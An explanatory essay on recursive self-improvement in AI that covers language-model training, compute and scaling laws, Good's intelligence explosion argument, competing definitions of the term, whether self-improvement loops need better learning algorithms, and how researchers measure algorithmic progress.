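# The role of algorithmic improvement in recursive self-improvement of AI systems

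## How an AI system is built, and what recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build successors that are better at building further successors, with or without human involvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer one. For decades the idea attracted more interest outside universities than inside them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026), the company now delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models.

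How far such a loop can go may depend on whether the AI systems contribute better learning methods, or better data, tools and chips for existing methods. To tell these apart, one needs to know roughly how a model is built.

### Training a language model

Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a very large formula that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, a computer picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. The formula's output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. A training program finds their values automatically.

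As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, developers start by collecting, cleaning and filtering an immense body of text, removing duplicates and harmful material. They then pretrain the model, which requires large amounts of data and computation. The model's weights start at random values. The training program feeds in text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, calculates which small change to each weight would have raised that probability, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

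The error that the program tries to reduce is called the loss. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives three bits. Researchers average the loss over a long text. For small models, loss is also a less noisy measure than exam-style tests. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods by a form of loss because its models, which had about 147 million weights, scored so close to chance on standard language tests that noise made those comparisons unreliable.

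A pretrained model continues text, but it does not yet reliably follow instructions. Developers correct this in post-training. They usually begin by training the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model trained on people's preferences or, in mathematics and coding, a program that checks the result. One common method is group relative policy optimisation, which Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, trace to the DeepSeekMath model. It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question, so it does not need a second model to estimate the expected score.

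Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. For pretraining, researchers use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a list of open models. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations for its training.

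Using a model takes far less computation than training it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts two operations per weight for each token of generated text, because the program makes no corrections to the weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a model the size of Qwen3-8B therefore takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, and training the model took as much computation as generating some hundred billion such answers. Reinforcement learning involves both generation and training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten operations per weight for each token, which covers writing the attempts, running them through a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights.

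Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a formula that describes this is a scaling law. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat as basic the "Chinchilla" law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It has the form

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the loss, and E is a floor, the unpredictability of text that no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The exponents α and β are well below 1, so improvement by scale alone becomes expensive. If, for illustration, the removable part of the loss falls with the 0.15th power of compute, then halving it takes about a hundred times as much compute. For reinforcement learning the picture is murkier, since companies have kept most of their scaling laws to themselves.

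### The learning algorithm, the model and its answers

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data and computation into a trained model, which is essentially a file of weights. The algorithm includes the architecture (the layout of the formula), the objective (the loss or the reward), the update rule that adjusts the weights, and the training schedule. The trained model then produces answers. The algorithm, the model, and the answers can each improve while the other two stay the same.

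Suppose a model writes a faulty program, receives an error message and fixes the fault. The program is now better, but the model's weights haven't changed, so it may make the same mistake again. Liu and colleagues do not count a revised answer as a lasting improvement to the system, even if someone keeps it, unless the revision also changes something reusable. One reusable part is the scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around a model that let it act as an agent. A developer who adds an instruction to run the tests before answering has changed the scaffold, and the benefit carries over to later tasks. Further training on a thousand repaired programs changes the weights, which improves that particular model from then on.

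A new update rule that reaches the same loss with half the operations is a different sort of gain, because it halves the computation for anyone who trains a model with it, whatever the model is for. It is an algorithmic improvement in the strict sense, meaning a change in how a model learns rather than in its data, hardware or training time. Such an improvement lowers the scaling-law curve, whereas adding weights and data moves a model along it.

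### Good's argument

Good drafted his paper in 1963, before any of this machinery existed, but he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
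4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are close to true by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the conclusion follows "unquestionably", as Good claims. A better designer produces a still better one only if its ability has grown more than the difficulty of the next design problem. Good's conclusion assumes, in effect, that each design step is no harder than the last, and he gives no argument for this.

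In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how it could fail. Perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields only 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, they compound to about 21% in total, no matter how many generations follow. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but there is no intelligence explosion. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or might correlate poorly with design skill. Chalmers nonetheless took the argument seriously, partly because the thesis only has to hold for one class of systems, over enough steps to get far beyond human ability.

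Good left open what the machines would improve. He once remarked that a machine could change itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment", which means hardware. Chalmers, 45 years later, thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, and that nobody had come close to the right algorithms.

### Competing meanings of the term

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is newer than the argument. It probably comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who meant a machine redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. People have since used it to mean several different things, often inconsistently, as Cunningham and colleagues complain. Its broadest sense covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology in history, such as the computers engineers use to design new ones.

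Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, use "recursive self-improvement" much more narrowly, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. They add, "We are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the same phrase for AI that merely helps speed up AI research, and Anthropic already saw early signs of that. The article also reported Clark's forecast that there is a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could easily think the early signs and the forecast are about the same thing.

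Other writers focus less on who does the work than on whether the loop gains strength. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each new system to be better at improving AI than the system that helped build it. The new system must either make a similar-sized advance with less effort or get further on the same budget, and such gains must continue in later systems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) looks for the point at which the extra research productivity from a better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of research. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had earlier drawn a similar distinction between weak and strong RSI. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang summarize it in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), weak RSI improves performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and runs into diminishing returns, whereas strong RSI improves the ability to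 improve.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), by contrast, uses the term very inclusively in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He counts cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so "self" need not mean a single program that rewrites its own code. The inclusive meaning has one clear advantage, which is that it leaves open whether the loop speeds up.

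### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Definitions from Cunningham and colleagues clear up much of the confusion. AI research is automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people at that point, because new methods spread slowly or regulations require it. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems can make AI progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They define an intelligence explosion strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Good's own use of the term was looser and required only that machines leave people far behind.

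Automating AI research does not necessarily make progress accelerate, as an example with invented figures shows. In the example, AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. They aim to raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The first doubling of efficiency takes one year, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research the AI systems can do in a year on the same chips. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before it.

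| Work for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Years taken by the first four doublings | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1, 2, 4, 8 | slows down |
| 2 times as much | 1, 1, 1, 1 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as much | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | speeds up |

Full automation does not guarantee acceleration: every row of the table assumes research without humans, but progress accelerates only in the bottom row. Acceleration doesn't require full automation either. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires only that human labour stay constant, so a research staff of fixed size could in principle produce it if their AI tools improved fast enough.

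In the bottom row the intervals add up to four years, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into that time, which is an explosion in the strict sense. This can't happen if each round of the loop has a minimum length. If training a new model and putting it to work takes at least three months, and each round brings one doubling, the pace levels off at four doublings a year, which is extraordinarily fast but finite. Ord shows that explosive growth of this kind always requires the time for one round of the loop, the generation time, to approach zero. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. The models are useful if they describe part of the curve before another limit slows growth.

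We need evidence to tell which row actual AI research resembles, and three questions bear on this. First, does the loop need better learning algorithms, or can better answers, data, tools and chips keep it going with existing algorithms? Second, how can researchers measure an improvement in a learning algorithm when better data and larger training runs raise the same scores at the same time? Third, what do the measurements imply for takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it?

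## Does the loop need better learning algorithms?

An AI system that works on its successor can improve a single answer, the scaffold around the model, the training data, the use of the hardware, or the learning algorithm. Which of these could drive a loop depends on whether the successor inherits the gain and whether the gain makes it better at improving AI. For example, a successor that inherits an improvement in writing poetry may be no better at research.

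| What improves | Example | Does a successor inherit it? | Is the successor a better improver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | A model revises a proof until it is correct | Only if someone keeps the proof where the successor can learn from it or look it up | Only if the answer helps with AI research |
| Scaffold | An agent adds a step that checks its experiments for mistakes | Yes, if developers run the new model in the same scaffold | Yes, if the step helps with research |
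| Training data | A model writes and checks 100,000 programming exercises | Yes, through training | Yes, if the exercises teach skills that research needs |
| Use of hardware | An agent rewrites a program so that chips stand idle less often | Yes, on the same kind of chip | Indirectly: the same chips can train a larger model or run more AI researchers |
| Learning algorithm | An agent finds an update rule that reaches the same loss with half the operations | Yes, in later training runs that use the rule | Indirectly: cheaper training leaves room for a larger model or more experiments |

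Learning algorithms are clearly not alone in passing both tests. Anyone who thinks that the loop depends on them needs a further argument.

### The case for learning algorithms

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) used "recursion" for what happens when an AI gets the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". In his example, the AI has to find a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI itself uses X. It can install the improved version and then use its better memory on the next problem, which may be redesigning another part of itself.

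Human progress, in his view, works differently. People have added to their knowledge and have improved their methods of gaining it, above all through science, but their brains have stayed much the same for ten thousand years. Inventing physics does not rewire the physicist. Yudkowsky compared the difference to interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total return grows in a straight line:

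y = m × t

If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated, and the result is exponential:

dy/dt = m × y

He used these equations to show why past trends, which formed without this feedback, are a poor guide to a future that has it. He did not think such equations could describe a self-improving AI. The economist Robin Hanson replied that one can describe almost any new thing as either unprecedented or another example of something familiar, and that growth had opened new channels for growth before.

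Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of the argument about training in *AI4AI-Bench*, which tests whether AI agents can improve training algorithms. They argue that this ability matters more than others because faster programs are limited by the chip and data run short, but a better objective or update rule changes the "exchange rate" between computation and capability for all later training runs. They conclude that any loop in which gains build on one another would have to get most of them from better training algorithms.

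The combined argument goes roughly like this:

1. Recursive self-improvement needs gains that successors inherit and that raise their ability to improve AI.
2. Better answers from a fixed system leave nothing behind unless they enter training.
3. Gains from data and from hardware use have ceilings.
4. A better learning algorithm improves every later training run, including the run that produces the next AI researcher.
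5. A loop that keeps going must therefore depend mainly on better learning algorithms.

The two versions fit together well, but they are about different algorithms. Yudkowsky meant the algorithms an AI thinks with, while Chi and colleagues mean the ones that train it. A language model's weights contain both what it knows and how it reasons, so ordinary training on new data can change its "cognitive algorithms" without any change to the learning algorithm. A new update rule, however, does not improve the model that invented it. The 2008 argument is therefore a reason to think that the loop must change how the AI thinks, by whatever means, and only the 2026 argument is specifically about the training procedure.

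### Better at tasks or better at improving

Recursive self-improvement requires, almost by definition, that gains raise the ability to improve, but this requirement excludes many kinds of progress. Liu and colleagues use "improver" to mean whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to an AI system. A company could produce a better model every few months with the same improver, and this progress would not show that the next improvement had become any easier to find.

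*From Grind to Grasp* uses "positive recursive gain" for cases where a system contributes to a new one that can improve AI more efficiently than the old one. The old system counts as contributing if changing some part of it would have changed how the new one came about.

Each improvement is always measured relative to the system that made it. Otherwise, a successor could look like a better improver merely because it started closer to some fixed score. The evaluator and the way of counting work must stay the same across generations.

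The criterion does not refer to learning algorithms, and a small example in the paper satisfies it without changing one. A program looks for words in an unordered catalogue, using the same search procedure throughout. As it searches, it divides the entries into groups and stores them so that later searches can start from one. Each round takes less work than the one before and brings two more words within reach of a fixed budget. Undoing the first division made in a round removes the saving in the next, which shows that the saving comes from the stored groups.

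This example differs greatly from AI research, and its list of searches is finite. The paper also derives a more general limit. If the first improvement takes w₀ steps, and the size of the improvement and the information available stay the same, the number of steps can fall at most w₀ − 1 times, because each fall saves at least one step. A longer sequence requires bigger improvements or more information. But the example does show that a system can, in principle, become better at improving without a better learning algorithm.

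### How answers outlast the task

Answers have no lasting effect on a model unless they enter training. Many answers in chatbot conversations never do, but developers put answers into training all the time.

Suppose a model succeeds in one in twenty attempts at a type of programming problem. If it makes 16 independent attempts at each of 1,000 problems, it will solve about 560 of them at least once. A test program picks out the correct solutions, and training on them makes the model more likely to succeed at the first attempt. The next round can then use harder problems. STaR, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey, trains on written-out reasoning in this way. In another, Absolute Zero, the model also makes up the problems, and a computer checks them by running code. The learning algorithm stays the same from round to round, but the model's weights change as it trains on the answers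 it used computation to find.

A problem that the model never solves provides no solution to learn from, and without a reliable check on its answers, the model may learn to repeat its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that a model that revises its own answers typically stops improving after a few rounds, and that its answers often get worse without outside feedback.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, is an impressive example of this kind of learning. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The system plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. Later searches use the improved network.

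*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, estimates that search adds around 2,000 Elo rating points to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. With a 400-point lead, the stronger player should score about 91%. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games, and during training it rediscovered the standard corner openings that Go players study, then moved on to better variations.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-driven route to RSI and a route through better code and designs, which it calls "memetic" and "genetic", terms borrowed from human evolution. Its example of the memetic route is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play while its learning rule and the rest of its genetic setup stayed fixed. The paper also describes a cooperative route, in which agents specialise and the efficiency gains support a larger group of agents.

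AlphaZero is a good example of a loop that works without new algorithms. Each network produces better training data for its successor, but only in board games, and further gains take increasing amounts of compute. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the Elo rating of such systems rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each further 100 points multiplies the total compute by the same factor. If improvement is measured in Elo points, each successor therefore needs more work for the same gain, whereas positive recursive gain would mean needing less.

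Systems of this type eventually level off, for reasons that differ from game to game. In Connect Four, Pentago and Hex, the limit came from the game rather than the learning algorithm. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), ratings at Connect Four and Pentago climbed steadily with compute until the programs played perfectly and had nothing left to learn. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports almost perfect play at Hex on a 9 × 9 board in about three hours on a single graphics card, although the time needed grew roughly exponentially with board size.

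The chess program described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), by contrast, stopped gaining much while still about 400 Elo points below the upper end of the range for Stockfish 13, a strong conventional engine. More training might have added some tens of points, but closing the gap would probably have required changes to the training recipe. The proposed changes are a larger network, more search during self-play, less reuse of each game, and a larger store of past games. These would alter sizes and settings but not the update rule, so the need for them doesn't look like evidence for the importance of algorithms.

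Answers can also outlast the task without entering the model's weights. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *From Grind to Grasp* describes a paper that appeared the next day, for which researchers had used a language model to read the formal version of the proof and derive a further result from it. Nobody had to retrain a model on the proof first. Software tools, notes and research papers work in the same way, and Genewein and colleagues include them all in the data-driven route. The premise is therefore too narrow, because it's enough to store an answer where the next system can find and use it.

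A deeper difficulty with contrasting answers and algorithms is that a new learning algorithm is itself an answer, which an agent produces by writing code. Anything that improves the agent's answers, including a better scaffold or more time to think, may help it find better algorithms. The loop might then produce better algorithms while something else keeps it running.

### How high the ceilings are

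The speedup from using hardware more efficiently has a ceiling that can be calculated, because a chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second and move only a limited amount of data in and out of memory. Suppose a training run uses 40% of the operations its chips could perform in theory. Perfect programs and perfect communication between the chips would make the run 2.5 times as fast, a little more than one doubling, while a self-sustaining acceleration needs repeated doublings.

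AI systems might raise this ceiling by helping to design better chips. Genewein and colleagues count chip designs among the "genetic" improvements, along with architectures and optimizers. But factories still need time to make the chips, however good the design is.

The case for a ceiling on data is weaker. Chi and colleagues point out that people have written only a finite amount of text, that text written by models largely repeats what the models already contain, and that loss falls slowly as the amount of data grows. For example, if the data term in the scaling law falls with the 0.3rd power of the number of tokens, halving that term takes about ten times as many tokens. These arguments concern the quantity of data, but developers may also gain from choosing or writing better text, and some researchers credit better data with most of the recent progress.

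Experiments support the worry about repetition. When each generation of models learns from the unfiltered output of the generation before, the text loses its variety and the models deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a very small share of such text can cause collapse, so enlarging the training set stops helping. But the checked solutions in the programming example are different, because the test program adds information the model lacked about which of its attempts were right. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about answers that a model has improved through search or longer thinking. They also mention simulations and interaction with the world as sources of new data that grow with computation. They think a shortage of data might slow progress without stopping it.

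This answer works best where a computer can check the result. For other tasks, the same paper describes an "evaluation problem", which is that nobody has a fast and reliable way to score general intelligence beyond the human level. This would hinder the search for better algorithms as much as the production of better data, because researchers also need to know whether a new algorithm has produced a better model.

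Learning algorithms must also have a limit, because training a model of a given ability takes some minimum amount of computation. The case for algorithms therefore depends on current ones being far from that limit, which nobody has shown. Yudkowsky's argument from evolution suggests that they might be. Natural selection works without insight, yet it went from something like a chimpanzee brain to a human brain with only about a fourfold increase in size, and he saw no sign that it was running out of improvements. Hanson thought the fourfold increase fell far short of showing that much room for improvement remained. Even if Yudkowsky was right about brains, it would take a further argument to show that the same holds for algorithms that train neural networks.

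### What a better algorithm passes on

Chi and colleagues give several examples of algorithmic improvements that researchers developed once and have benefited from ever since, including Adam, a widely used update rule, and group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method. These are good examples of inheritance, but "every later training run" is too strong, and the benchmark itself contains a counterexample.

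One of its tasks is to train a small language model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The original code used group relative policy optimisation and produced a model that solved 17% of the test puzzles. The agents that achieved a perfect score instead generated large numbers of puzzles, used a solver to label every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate the solver. Imitation beat the original method because the agents had found better data. The paper counts new data and new sources of supervision as changes to "how the model learns", although its introduction treats data as a separate level with a ceiling. Its results therefore cover more than algorithmic improvement in the strict sense.

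One inherited gain does not always lead to another, and Yudkowsky gave two examples. An optimizing compiler, which translates programs into faster machine code, can optimize its own code. This makes it perhaps 50% faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could modify its own rules for finding useful rules. It made some real improvements, including a few to the rules that governed the improvements, and then stopped improving. Both programs were too weak to go further without human help.

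Yudkowsky expected a more capable AI either to stall like these programs or to improve extremely fast. He thought steady progress in between would require an unlikely coincidence in how quickly returns diminished. Whether or not he was right, the examples show that a program can improve its own algorithms without creating a loop.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) questions whether a better-trained model is also better at improving AI. He agrees that AI agents are becoming useful for tasks such as lowering a model's loss. But users may not find a model with a lower loss more productive, and he thinks it is "a big leap" from models that get better at some things to models that are better at building themselves and designing experiments. He says the best researchers make many ideas work together, while current agents are good at improving one metric at a time. If he is right,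 a new learning algorithm could carry over to all later training runs and still contribute little to the loop. The same objection applies to better data, unless the data teach research skills directly.

### Four hard cases

**Longer thinking on one problem.** In the terms of *From Grind to Grasp*, a model that solves a problem by thinking for a week instead of an hour is the same system with a larger work budget. Its abilities have not changed, so the next problem of this difficulty will take another week. Solving a crossword this way adds nothing to the loop, but if the model finds a better update rule, later models inherit the result, even though the model that found it has learned nothing. Longer thinking can thus start a round of the loop, but the developer has to provide the larger work budget again in the next round.

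**A self-rewriting scaffold.** Zhang and colleagues list several systems, including STOP, the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, that can rewrite the code around their own language model. This code may include the procedure for proposing and testing changes, so a rewrite can make the system better at rewriting. Such a system is probably the closest existing thing to Yudkowsky's AI that replaces algorithm X with something better, and it does this without changing the weights or the learning algorithm. These systems are limited because the same fixed model does the reasoning after every rewrite. They also rely on human-written benchmarks to judge whether a change helped.

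**A faster kernel.** A kernel is a program that carries out one basic operation on an AI chip. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. The chip moves less data but produces exactly the same result. A model trained with FlashAttention learns no more from each token, so this is not an algorithmic improvement. But a kernel that doubles the speed of training saves the company as much money as an update rule that halves the number of operations.

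The kernel may even help the loop more than an update rule would. An update rule helps only with training, while the kernel can also make finished models run faster, so that more AI researchers can immediately run on the same chips. However, the hardware limit allows only a limited number of such improvements.

**A new optimizer.** Chi and colleagues mention Lion, an optimizer, or update rule, that researchers discovered with a search program. Lion easily passes the test of inheritance because others can use it in their training runs. But finding it did not make the search program better at searching. To close the loop, someone has to train a new model with the new optimizer, use the compute it saves to make that model more capable, and put the model to work on finding the next optimizer. This needs a complete training run, while a rewritten scaffold can take effect within minutes. Loops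 through the scaffold may therefore have a far shorter generation time than loops through the learning algorithm, even if they lead to less improvement.

### Necessary for which kind of loop?

Not every self-improvement loop needs better learning algorithms. AlphaZero's networks trained better successors for as long as there was more to learn about the game, and a scaffold can rewrite the code it uses to make rewrites. If "recursive self-improvement" means an AI that redesigns its own cognitive algorithms, those algorithms must change by definition, but training on new data can change them.

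It is less clear whether a *long-lasting* loop needs better learning algorithms. The best evidence that it does not is human history. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had used knowledge to gain more knowledge for thousands of years while their brains stayed roughly constant, and Genewein and colleagues think that culture and the division of labour did more than genes to raise human abilities in the recent past. But the comparison is imperfect, because the number of people also grew enormously, which was a large increase in "hardware", and progress was very slow by the standards of AI research. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems, unlike people, can quickly rewrite their own "genetic" code, so changes to that code might matter much more for them than genetic changes did for humans.

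Today's self-improvement loops tend to level off, but this does not show that they lack a better learning algorithm, since many of them seem to lack a reliable check on their own work. A loop could also last a long time with existing methods if better AI brought in the money to buy more chips. And progress can speed up without any positive recursive gain. *From Grind to Grasp* observes that more contributors, shared results and larger resources may outweigh the growing amount of work that each advance requires. New learning algorithms would surely help a long-lasting loop, and may turn out to be the largest part of it, but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

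The claim is strongest for a loop on a fixed stock of chips. In a post written a day after the first, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improves itself too slowly to matter until it gets a vast number of additional computers. He thought the extra computers alone might set off an explosion, just as piling up more uranium can start a chain reaction although each atom behaves as before. A loop without additional chips can't take off this way, and better kernels can offer at most a few doublings.

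Dividing the work among more agents doesn't get around the problem either. *From Grind to Grasp* reports an estimate by Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published results on a security benchmark, that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and that sixteen needed about twice as many as four. The agents may finish sooner, but they use more computation. Genewein and colleagues find that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel and seldom from real specialisation.

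With a fixed set of chips, the remaining way to improve AI systems is to get more capability out of each operation. Better scaffolds can do some of this, but the model inside them limits how much. Beyond that, the loop needs software progress, which means any reduction in the training compute required for a given capability. Software progress can come from better data as well as better algorithms, so the loop strictly needs better learning algorithms only if better data cannot supply enough of that progress.

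## How algorithmic progress is defined and measured

Researchers measure software progress by comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach the same level of capability at different dates, because a higher test score alone may only reflect the use of more compute. Most of them call the result "algorithmic progress", although it includes gains from better data.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

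If the cheapest way to reach some level of capability takes F operations of training, algorithmic efficiency is

A = 1 / F

Only changes in A matter, so one can set A to 1 in a reference year. If reaching the level took 10²⁴ operations in that year and 2 × 10²³ a year later, efficiency has risen from 1 to 5. Effective compute combines efficiency with C, the compute of a training run:

effective compute = A × C

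A developer who uses 10²⁴ operations in the second year gets a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁴ operations with the older methods and data.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI explains algorithmic progress using a graph with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. A rising line shows the capability achieved with each amount of compute. Better software shifts the line to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute saved in reaching the same capability, and the vertical distance is the capability gained with the same compute.

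Growth in efficiency multiplies growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and if efficiency rises tenfold, it grows 50-fold. After three years, effective compute would be about 3,400 times larger in the first case and 125,000 times larger in the second.

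A single value of A makes sense only if the old and new lines are parallel. A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so it saves more compute in a large training run than in a small one. The rate of progress then depends on the size of the training run. Most estimates below assume parallel lines, mainly because researchers lack the data to check.

To turn a total saving into a yearly rate, one takes a root. If the compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor R over n years, the average yearly factor is

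R^(1/n)

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out to a factor of about 2.5 a year, or a halving every nine months. Training time is an imperfect measure of training compute, however, because training also speeds up when chips are idle less often.

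### Finding the least compute for a fixed capability

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this kind of measurement to neural networks. They re-implemented later networks to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Later networks needed fewer passes through the training images, and usually fewer operations per pass. The result also depended on how efficiently AlexNet's developers had trained it. If they had used only 62 passes, the measured improvement would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44.

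Today's large language models cost too much for outsiders to retrain, so later researchers have used models that companies had already released. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose a level of capability, such as a score of 30 on an index of benchmarks.
2. Find the first model that reached it and has a known or estimated training compute.
3. Go forward in time, keeping each model that reached the level with less compute than any model before it.
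4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for these models and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly rate.
5. Repeat this for other levels and take an average.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the procedure to models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. At a score of 30, the line is based on five models, and the compute requirement falls 17-fold a year. The rate is 9-fold at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, almost 30,000-fold at 45, and only 2-fold at 50. The median over all levels is 16-fold, while an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels is 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60 for the title.

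The absurd results come from fitting lines to a few models released close together. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, but about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because anyone made a huge discovery that week. Similarly, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

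Scher checked the faster rate against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and did better on the benchmarks. An 11-fold saving in that time corresponds to about 46-fold a year. But the newer model generated around 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, which offset some of the saving in training.

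A commenter on the post objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, were driving the results. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim about these models but still thought that a method with such scattered results was unreliable. Even so, their forecasts were similar. Scher predicted that the compute needed for a score of about 65 would fall roughly 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the commenter predicted 13-fold.

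Scher's figures measure *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. Later developers know that the goal is possible, often know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. An AI system that improves itself beyond the frontier has none of these advantages. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant rate is how quickly better software would improve the best models if compute stayed the same. This is harder to observe, because it requires knowing what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute.

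### Fitting capability to compute and date

Researchers can also measure algorithmic progress by fitting a formula to all the models, not just the record holders, to estimate the separate effects of compute and time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* and found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% interval from under four months to 25 months.

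Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the approach to text. They began with the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that each weight and each token of data becomes more useful every year at a steady rate:

L = E + a / (N × e^(gt))^α + b / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the growth rates of efficiency in using weights and in using data, respectively. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates sum to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if efficiency in using weights doubles every 24 months and efficiency in using data doubles every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

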